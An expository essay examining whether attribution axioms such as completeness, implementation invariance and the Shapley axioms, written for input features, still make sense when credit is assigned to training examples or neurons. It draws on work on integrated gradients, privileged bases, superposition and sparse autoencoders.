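# Whether attribution axioms still make sense for training examples and neurons

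## The axioms as stated for input features

Attribution in machine learning divides credit for a model's output among the things that produced it. If a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "dog", an attribution method gives each pixel a number for its share of that score. Pixels are input features, the separate values that make up one input. Researchers also apply similar methods to training examples and to components, which are internal parts of a trained model, such as neurons. Anything that receives an attribution score is called a unit.

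Attributions are hard to check because nobody can look up a pixel's true share of the credit. Many designers of attribution methods therefore justify their scores with axioms, which are conditions they think any reasonable division of credit must meet. They wrote these axioms for input features. Whether the axioms still make sense for a training example or a neuron depends on their assumptions, which we can identify only from the exact wording.

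### Six axioms and integrated gradients

The best-known list of attribution axioms comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They treat a network as a function $F$ that maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to a number between 0 and 1. They also use a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. An attribution is a list of $n$ numbers, where $A_i(x, x', F)$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output, relative to the baseline. They justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

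They turned to axioms because experiments did not settle the matter. One common test changes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops. But the altered image may look like nothing the network met in training, and the output may drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. Their axioms are these:

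- *Completeness*: the scores sum to the difference between output and baseline output, $\sum_i A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) - F(x')$.
- *Sensitivity (a)*: if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(x, x', F) \neq 0$.
- *Sensitivity (b)*, also known as the dummy axiom: if $F$ does not depend on $x_i$ at all, then $A_i(x, x', F) = 0$.
- *Implementation invariance*: if $F(z) = G(z)$ for every input $z$, then $A(x, x', F) = A(x, x', G)$, however differently engineers built the two networks.
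- *Linearity*: $A(x, x', aF + bG) = a\,A(x, x', F) + b\,A(x, x', G)$ for any numbers $a$ and $b$.
- *Symmetry preservation*: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, and if $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(x, x', F) = A_j(x, x', F)$.

Sensitivity (a) rules out the simplest method, which scores a feature by the gradient, the slope of the output at the input. For example, suppose a network has one feature and computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though it accounts for the entire change in output from the baseline.

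A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training can end at different parameter settings that compute the same function. The argument for implementation invariance is that attribution scores should not depend on which of these settings training happened to reach. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through the network, violate the axiom because they replace gradients with finite differences. The chain rule makes gradients independent of the intermediate steps, but it does not hold for finite differences in general.

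The method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The score for feature $i$ is the average slope in that feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the distance the feature travels. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. The distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

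Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that the original proof assumes too little about $F$. They proved the result for functions of bounded steepness that have a gradient at almost every point of the path. The second condition fails for $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The partial derivatives don't exist at any point on that line, so integrated gradients is undefined.

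Sundararajan and colleagues also took sensitivity (a) to be a consequence of completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this holds for integrated gradients but not in general. A method could assign the entire difference in output to a feature that never changed and zero to the feature that did, and its scores would still sum to that difference. Integrated gradients cannot do this because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ makes the score of any unchanged feature zero.

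### How the uniqueness claim failed and what replaced it

A list of axioms supports a method most strongly when no other method satisfies it. Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims, neither of which is true as worded. The first is that path methods, which integrate the gradient along a straight or curved path from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness together. The second is that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

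They based the claim about path methods on a theorem Friedman published in 2004 about cost sharing, the economic problem of splitting a joint bill. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that the theorem assumes, as is true of bills, that the total never falls when somebody demands more and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall when a feature rises, so negative scores must be allowed. Once they are, paths that double back on themselves also satisfy the four axioms.

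Integrating the gradient along a path that is not monotone can give a feature a negative score even if increasing that feature never decreases the function. For example, let $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Choose a path that first goes once around the unit square, through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then goes through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. This path gives $x_1$ a score of $-1$ and $x_2$ a score of 2. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_1$ has a negative score even though increasing it never decreases $F$ anywhere in the square. Averages over monotone paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction, cannot produce this result, and Friedman's theorem is about exactly those averages.

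The repair is to add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if $F$ never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average over monotone path methods. The proof adds to $F$ a linear term steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear term.

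The claim about symmetry fails for the simpler reason that symmetry preservation restricts a method only when two features have the same input value and the same baseline value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so the resulting method satisfies the axiom but differs from integrated gradients. They concede that the construction is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

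Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved uniqueness from other premises:

1. Among monotone path methods, only integrated gradients preserves symmetry and is also affine scale invariant, which means that scores stay the same when somebody converts a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
2. Among all baseline methods, only integrated gradients satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality concerns functions that depend only on the sum of the features: with a zero baseline, each score must then be proportional to the feature's value.
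3. Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity also single it out. Under symmetric monotonicity, if $F$ is nowhere steeper in feature $i$ than $G$ is in feature $j$, the score per unit of change for $i$ in $F$ may not exceed that for $j$ in $G$. Networks with ReLU units need non-decreasing positivity as well, or a version of the axiom that does without derivatives.
4. For analytic functions (those that a power series represents around every point), it is enough to fix the scores on products of powers and to require that scores behave continuously as Taylor approximations improve. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and $x_2$ a share of 1/101.

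None of the four lists includes implementation invariance, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a method as a rule that takes only $F$, the input and the baseline, so it cannot depend on how the network is wired. They think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and use the rarer axioms to indicate where integrated gradients is the right choice.

I think the lesson for other units is a sobering one.

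A whole family of methods satisfies the familiar axioms, and the conditions used to choose among them are harder to apply to training examples and neurons. For example, a condition about converting units of measurement doesn't apply to a training example that is either in the data set or out of it. For neurons, even the restriction to monotone paths can fail. Conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons, follows a neuron's activation as the input moves along a straight line, and Lundstrom and colleagues note that this activation may rise and fall on the way.

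### Shapley values, and efficiency as completeness

An older set of axioms comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players should divide what they earn together. A game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a utility function $v$, which gives every coalition $S \subseteq N$ a number, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the four axioms for the scores $\phi_i(v)$ as follows:

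- *Efficiency*: $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
- *Symmetry*: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither player, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- *Dummy*: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- *Linearity*: $\phi_i(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi_i(v) + \beta\,\phi_i(w)$.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four, the Shapley value:

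$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket holds the marginal contribution of player $i$ to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the players arrive in random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So the Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. (Without efficiency a wider class of rules qualifies, the semivalues.)

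To apply this to features, let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in $S$ keep their input values and all others take their baseline values, minus the baseline output: $v(S) = F(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S}) - F(x')$. The full coalition then has utility $F(x) - F(x')$, and efficiency becomes $\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x')$, which is completeness. Integrated gradients evaluates the model at points on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, while the Shapley value evaluates it at all $2^n$ mixtures of input and baseline.

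For $F = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, setting only feature 1 to its input value gives 3, setting only feature 2 gives 1, and setting both gives 6. If feature 1 is set first, it adds 3 and feature 2 adds the remaining 3. If feature 2 is set first, it adds 1 and feature 1 adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, feature 1 contributes 4 and feature 2 contributes 2, which sum to 6.

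The same game shows why the axioms allow only one attribution. It is the sum of three simpler games: one assigns 3 to any coalition with feature 1, one assigns 1 to any coalition with feature 2, and one assigns 2 only when both are present. In each, the dummy axiom gives zero to any feature that doesn't affect the value, and symmetry and efficiency together split the value equally among the rest. By linearity, feature 1 gets $3 + 1 = 4$ and feature 2 gets $1 + 1 = 2$. Every game can be broken up this way, whatever the number of features.

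Integrated gradients also gives 4 and 2 here, but the two methods can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. The difference comes from two axioms with similar names. Shapley's symmetry axiom requires equal scores because the features are interchangeable as players, since either one alone leaves the output at 0. Symmetry preservation does not apply because the features have different input values, 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

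The baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients for $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. The baseline $(0,0)$ gives one half to each feature, while $(1,0)$ gives everything to $x_2$. Both results satisfy completeness, because the attributions sum to the change in output from the chosen baseline.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the axioms are too restrictive even for input features. They prove that any method with completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity gives each feature a score equal to a gradient at some reference point times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is bounded by a quantity that grows with the number of features and the curvature of the function. Methods that meet these conditions therefore give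 similar scores on nearly linear models. On strongly curved models the bound is loose, and the scores can differ widely. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the total, while integrated gradients gives $x_2$ less than a hundredth. Their other objection, that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction, is harder to answer. For example, if a function always equals 5, sensitivity (b) gives every feature a score of zero, but completeness without a baseline requires the scores to sum to 5.

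### What the axioms take for granted about features

The formulas above rest on three facts about input features that are so ordinary that the axioms never mention them.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both evaluate a fixed function $F$ as its input features vary. But changing the training examples produces a different trained function, and changing a neuron alters the function whose output the scores are meant to divide.

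Input features are defined before the analysis starts, because a pixel or a table column exists whatever the model does with it. With training data, the analyst must choose whether the unit is a document, a sentence or a word, and with model components, whether it is a neuron, a layer or a direction that no single neuron represents.

An input feature can be set to its baseline value without changing the model. To compute $F(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})$, one sets the features outside $S$ to their baseline values and runs the network again. The direct way to remove a training example is to retrain the model without it. To remove a neuron, one must choose a replacement for its output and pass that value to later layers that were trained with the original output.

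Methods have nonetheless crossed between feature, data and component attribution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose treating all three as one problem, which is to find a function that scores the chosen units for a given output. They group existing methods into perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and find all three techniques in each field. For instance, SHAP applies the Shapley value to features, Data Shapley applies it to training examples, and Neuron Shapley applies it to neurons. They also point to shared ideas, such as adding up effects along a path, and to shared tests, such as removing high-scoring units and measuring the damage.

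The main text of Zhang and colleagues' paper argues from techniques, concepts and evaluation, and does not claim that the axioms transfer. The paper lists the four Shapley properties in its appendix on features. Formally, the Shapley axioms do transfer, since the theorem holds for any utility function, including the accuracy of a retrained model. Whether they are desirable beyond input features remains open. Zhang and colleagues give a reason for doubt when they discuss TracIn, a method that adds up a training example's effects over the course of training. They count it as an advantage that TracIn avoids giving identical scores to duplicate training examples, but symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable units.

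## Choosing the unit and whether a neuron is a valid one

Unlike pixels, the units inside a network have to be chosen before anyone can score them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists three candidates that researchers call "features": single neurons, directions (weighted combinations of neurons), and the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns. Other methods divide up the weights instead. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, and the same vector has different coordinates on different axes. Neurons look like the obvious choice because the code already uses their axes.

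### One function, two sets of neuron scores

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $h = (3, 1)$, and the output is their weighted sum with weights $w = (1, 1)$. The output is 4, with neuron 1 contributing 3 and neuron 2 contributing 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give these scores with a baseline of zero, because the output is linear in the activations.

Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees, by multiplying $h$ by a rotation matrix $Q$, and undo the rotation in the next weights by using $Qw$ in place of $w$:

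$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Qh = (2\sqrt{2},\, -\sqrt{2}), \qquad Qw = (\sqrt{2},\, 0)$$

The output is still 4, and the two networks agree on every other input too, because rotating $w$ and $h$ by the same angle leaves $w \cdot h$ unchanged. But neuron 1 now contributes $2\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 4$ and neuron 2 contributes 0. Depending on the angle, neuron 1 can get any score from about $-0.24$ to $4.24$, and neuron 2 gets the rest of the 4.

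This violates none of the familiar axioms. Completeness holds because the scores sum to 4 at every angle. The dummy axiom holds because the output does not depend on neuron 2 after the 45-degree rotation. Implementation invariance does not apply, because it compares scores for inputs that two networks share, and these two networks share no neurons.

### Why a nonlinearity fixes the axes

The rotation leaves the network's function unchanged because everything around the layer is linear. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) shows in general that a two-layer linear network $f(x) = W_2W_1x$ equals $W_2O^{-1}OW_1x$ for any rotation $O$, so a single neuron could represent any feature in a network that computes the same function.

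Most hidden layers also apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so the rotation no longer preserves the network's function. Let $z$ be the vector that goes into the nonlinearity, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. For $z = (3, -1)$ the output is 3. If we rotate $z$ first, we get $Qz = (\sqrt{2}, -2\sqrt{2})$, ReLU turns this into $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, and the rotated output weights $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ give an output of 2. No other output weights recover the original function. It bends where $z_1 = 0$ or $z_2 = 0$, while the rotated one bends along the two diagonals, and output weights can change how sharp a bend is but not where it is.

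Axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a *privileged basis*. We can still reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weight, but neither change affects how much a neuron contributes to the sum.

A transformer's residual stream lacks this protection. The stream is a running total that passes from layer to layer. Attention blocks and MLP blocks (the parts that contain the neurons) each read from it through one matrix and add their results back through another. One can therefore rotate the stream, rotate all of these matrices to match, and leave the model's function unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that works identically on any perpendicular axes. A random rotation changed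 the test loss far less than changing the random seed does.

Yet the same model's coordinates did not look arbitrary. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if features point in random directions relative to the axes. Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, a statistic for heavy tails that equals 3 for a bell curve. It was far above 3 on the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They ruled out normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam rescales each parameter's update using that parameter's gradient history, so its steps depend on the axes in which the weights are stored.

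Later work supports them. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that keeps its gradient history in a rotated basis, and the extreme values almost disappeared. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that Adam makes two rotationally equivalent transformers diverge from the first training step. An axis of the residual stream can therefore have unusual statistics without playing any role in the function. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these learned as well as the ordinary model. A high score for one coordinate of the stream may therefore reflect the optimiser more than the computation.

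### Whether trained networks use their neurons' axes

The argument from nonlinearity shows that a layer's axes *can* matter. It doesn't show that training puts anything meaningful on them.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues ran an early test in *Network Dissection* (2017). They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept, such as "lamp", if the image regions where it fired most strongly overlapped enough with the regions people had labelled as lamps. Then they applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained here to recognise places. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, and partial rotations did less damage than full ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the classifier's output need not change. The drop is good evidence that the concepts aligned with individual neurons more than with arbitrary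 directions. But the test only measures what neurons respond to, and a neuron can respond to lamps without contributing much to the classifier's answer.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to work with different axes. They started with an image classifier that had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They randomly rotated the vector going into one layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything after it, and repeated this layer by layer. The later layers could not recover, and the error came close to that of a network whose early layers had never been trained.

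They also found that the good axes are not unique. Even with the best pairing of neurons between two networks trained from different random starts, the match hardly improved as the networks got wider. At most widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. So the axes matter within one trained model, but neuron 40 in one training run need not have any counterpart in the next, and its score describes only the weights from its own run.

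*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tests whether the activation function causes activations to line up with the neuron axes. A layer's neuron axes normally coincide with the axes of its activation function, so Bird separated them by building functions that act along other directions, for example 48 directions in a layer with 24 neurons. He trained small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) with these functions, then swept a narrow cone around the layer's activation space and counted the activation vectors inside it at each angle. The vectors clustered along or directly opposite the directions that the activation function favoured, and showed no preference for the neuron axes. Bird avoided Adam and normalisation so that nothing else could favour an axis, and he put no activation function directly before the layer he measured, so the clustering had to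 come from learned weights. The networks are tiny, but the experiment isolates a cause, which the other two do not. It suggests that a neuron is a good unit because of the activation function applied to it, and therefore only in layers that have one.

### A special axis can carry several concepts

Even a privileged axis may not have a single meaning. Neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also reports that short GPT-4 explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

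One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can store three concepts in them if it puts A along $(1, 0)$, B along $(0, 1)$ and C along $(1, 1)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ then means either C alone or A and B together. If the three concepts rarely occur at once, later layers can usually resolve the ambiguity correctly. With output weights of $(1, 1)$, each neuron gets a score of 1 in both cases. The scores correctly show which neurons contributed to the output, but not whether the contribution came from C or from A and B together.

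Whether the basis is privileged and whether each neuron means one thing are therefore separate questions. The rotation argument casts doubt on whether the score is well defined, while superposition casts doubt on how to interpret it but doesn't change how it is calculated.

### Neurons against dictionary features

The usual response to superposition is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a much larger learned dictionary. Researchers then use these entries as units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, and the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

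But a model doesn't come with a fixed list of dictionary features either. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs learn different features in different training runs, even on the same model. In its experiments, suitable design choices raised the average correlation between matched features to 0.80. The neurons of a fixed model, by contrast, don't change. An SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect, so some of the activation belongs to no feature, and a method that scores only the features will leave part of the output unassigned.

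For attribution, the readability of a unit matters less than whether a small number of units accounts for the behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares ways of finding the part of a hidden vector that carries a given variable. SAE features did no better than the vector's raw coordinates. The best method learns, with supervision, which directions to use.

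Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The parents are". They scored every unit, kept the highest scorers, set all other units to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also ran the reverse test, removing the highest scorers and keeping the rest.

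The choice of unit and the scoring method both mattered. Earlier studies had often represented "neurons" by the MLP's output, which is in the residual stream's coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity acts, and needed about 100 times fewer units. They suggest the privileged basis as the reason. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Switching to RelP, which takes gradients through a version of the model with its nonlinearities replaced by linear approximations, closed this gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

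I don't think this shows that neurons are valid units in general, because verb agreement is a simple and very frequent task. But it undermines earlier dismissals of neurons based on one scoring method applied at the wrong place in the network.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common such behaviours are. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, looked for neurons that repeatedly scored high together, and tested the resulting groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially but removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The other prompts may depend on many neurons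 at once, or the search may have missed the right groups.

Shilov and colleagues also studied a group that gives another reason to doubt single neurons as units. Its six neurons, in six layers, make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". They removed the other neurons in those layers, except for a few that are nearly always active, and then tried every subset of the six. The change in the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence, was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so all six would look irrelevant if we scored them by removing one at a time. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So the right unit is sometimes a neuron and sometimes a group, and we can't tell which from the architecture.

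### An axiom for coordinates

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to measure how much an activation in one layer owes to each activation in an earlier layer. They held that hidden layers have no obvious privileged basis, so anything that matters to the computation should not depend on the choice of axes. They added a fifth axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations, to four familiar ones that they believed only path methods satisfy.

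If we measure the activation vector from the baseline and choose axes so that the first one points along it, all the other coordinates are zero, just as they are at the baseline. Coordinates that haven't changed can't have influenced anything, so the axiom requires the first coordinate to get all the credit.

This singles out the straight-line path, and therefore integrated gradients, among averages over monotone paths. The proof uses a test function that punishes any departure from the line. In two dimensions, let $u$ be the coordinate along the activation vector and $v$ the coordinate at right angles to it. The path runs from $(0, 0)$ to $(L, 0)$, where $L$ is the vector's length. Take

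$$F(u, v) = u\,e^{-zv^2}, \qquad z > 0.$$

The output rises from 0 to $L$ along any path. By completeness, the score for $v$ is whatever the score for $u$ leaves over:

$$A_v = L - \int e^{-zv^2}\,du = \int \left(1 - e^{-zv^2}\right)du$$

On a monotone path each neuron moves only towards its final value, so $u$ never decreases and $A_v$ cannot be negative. $A_v$ is zero only if $v = 0$ along the whole path, which means the path is the straight line. Every other path gives some credit to a direction in which the activation vector has no component. Averaging over several such paths doesn't remove this credit, because positive scores cannot cancel one another. The same argument works in more dimensions with the sum of the squares of all the sideways coordinates.

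The Shapley value fails this axiom because it averages over paths that switch on one neuron at a time. For $h = (3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, each path goes through $(3, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, both off the line. If $z$ is large, nearly all of the output is attributed to the sideways direction. The axiom is also stronger than affine scale invariance, which covers changing the units of one coordinate but not mixing two coordinates.

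Its weakness is that, for every activation vector and every function, it gives the whole score to the direction in which the vector points. In the earlier example, with $h = (3, 1)$ and weights $(1, 1)$, pointing the first axis along $h$ changes the coordinates to roughly $(3.16, 0)$ and the weights to roughly $(1.26, 0.63)$, so the scores are 4 and 0. One of the Apollo researchers acknowledged that, on a single input, the relevant direction is always that of the activation vector. Every activation vector would then count as its own feature, which he called nonsense.

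Even that direction depends on the baseline. With a baseline of $(1, 1)$, the vector has moved by $(2, 0)$, so all the credit goes to neuron 1. The researchers had no principled way to choose between zero and the average activation.

A useful answer required finding a small set of directions that a network reuses across many inputs. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a method that combines the scores from single inputs by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root, even though the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness. In networks for modular addition and CIFAR-10 images, the method found features that interact more sparsely than those from principal component analysis. It brought no substantial improvement on language models.

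So the axiom helps in choosing a path once the axes are fixed, but it can't determine the axes. Its premise also fits some parts of a network better than others. Requiring consistency across axes seems reasonable in the residual stream, which has no architectural axes. Right after a per-neuron nonlinearity, certain axes are already special because of the architecture, and it is less clear why a score should have to make sense on all the others.

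### What to check before scoring neurons

Whether a neuron is a valid unit depends first on where it is in the network. Activations on either side of a per-neuron nonlinearity have fixed axes. For MLP outputs or the residual stream, a quick test is to rotate the vector at random, undo the rotation wherever the network reads it, and recompute the scores. If the network's output stays the same but the ranking changes, the ranking depends on the choice of axes. It is then safer to score a unit whose score doesn't change under rotation, such as the entire output of a block.

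Another useful check is whether a few high-scoring neurons reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and whether random neurons or SAE features do so equally well. This needs more than one attribution method, because the choice of method strongly affected the result for verb agreement. Removing neurons in groups as well as one at a time will catch cases like the six neurons for "an".

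Whether further checks are needed depends on the claim the scores are meant to support. Deciding which neurons to edit in one model requires none. Claiming that a neuron's score measures the role of a *concept* also requires checking what else activates that neuron on inputs unrelated to the task. A claim about what a training procedure produces requires several training runs, with neurons compared by what they do, because their positions in the layer don't correspond between runs.

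## Deciding which models count as the same

Implementation invariance is the rule that networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that attribution means assigning credit to the input features, a definition that doesn't refer to the network's implementation. When the units are neurons, attention heads or weights, attribution assigns credit to the implementation itself. Training examples are outside the model, so the axiom applies to them almost unchanged.

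### Neurons without counterparts

Read literally, the axiom would require neuron 1 to have the same score in any two networks that compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, never changes the function, so the score at position 1 would have to stay the same whichever neuron was there. Every neuron in the layer would therefore get the same score.

Letting each score move with its neuron avoids this, but only if every neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other. Consider two networks with two hidden neurons each:

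$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1) - 1$$

Networks A and B both compute $x$. When the input moves from a baseline of 0 to $-0.5$, the output falls by 0.5. In network A, the first neuron stays at 0 and the second accounts for the whole drop. In network B, the first neuron falls from 1 to 0.5 and accounts for the whole drop, while the second stays at 0. Network A's neurons switch on or off at $x = 0$ and network B's at $x = -1$, so no neuron in A matches any neuron in B. Networks that compute the same function can even have different numbers of neurons. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes that deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero doesn't change the function.

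### Reordering and rescaling

If we reorder or rescale a layer's neurons, each one still has an obvious counterpart in the new model. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes how multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $a$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ leaves the network's function unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. It is reasonable to require that a neuron keep its score under both changes.

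Almost any method passes the reordering test, since few methods use a neuron's position in the layer. Rescaling is more demanding. It multiplies the neuron's activation by $a$ and divides the gradient of the output with respect to that activation by $a$, so only their product stays the same. For example, take two neurons with activations 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 1 and 2, and rescale the second by $a = 10$:

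| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 before | Neuron 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Activation × gradient | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Rescaling reverses the ranking by activation and the ranking by gradient, although the network computes exactly what it did before.

Activation times gradient passes the rescaling test but can still be a poor score. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) objects that it can overshoot, using a unit that computes $f(x) = x$ followed by $g(y) = \max(y - 1, 0)$. At $x = 1.1$, the activation is 1.1 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1, but the output is only 0.1 higher than at $x = 0$. (The paper puts the input just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the overshoot disappears.) Conductance adds up the gradient over the whole path from the baseline and gives 0.1. Conductance also passes the rescaling test, because the factors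 of $a$ cancel at every point of the path.

Another weaker version of the axiom fixes one layer and ignores how the rest of the network works. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) splits a network into a function $h$ from the input to one layer's activations and a function $g$ from those activations to the output. A neuron's influence is the gradient of $g$ with respect to its activation, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Changing how $h$ or $g$ is computed doesn't affect the influence if the functions themselves stay the same, but rescaling a neuron in the chosen layer by a factor $a$ changes both functions and divides its influence by $a$.

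A score that fails the rescaling test can still be useful on one trained network. Leino and colleagues used such a score to find the most influential units in one layer of VGG16, an image classifier. They kept only those units in the layer and used the reduced network to detect a single class. For chainsaws, this found 71% of the images, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% when they chose units by activation. But the score's ranking partly reflects the units' scales, which the function doesn't determine.

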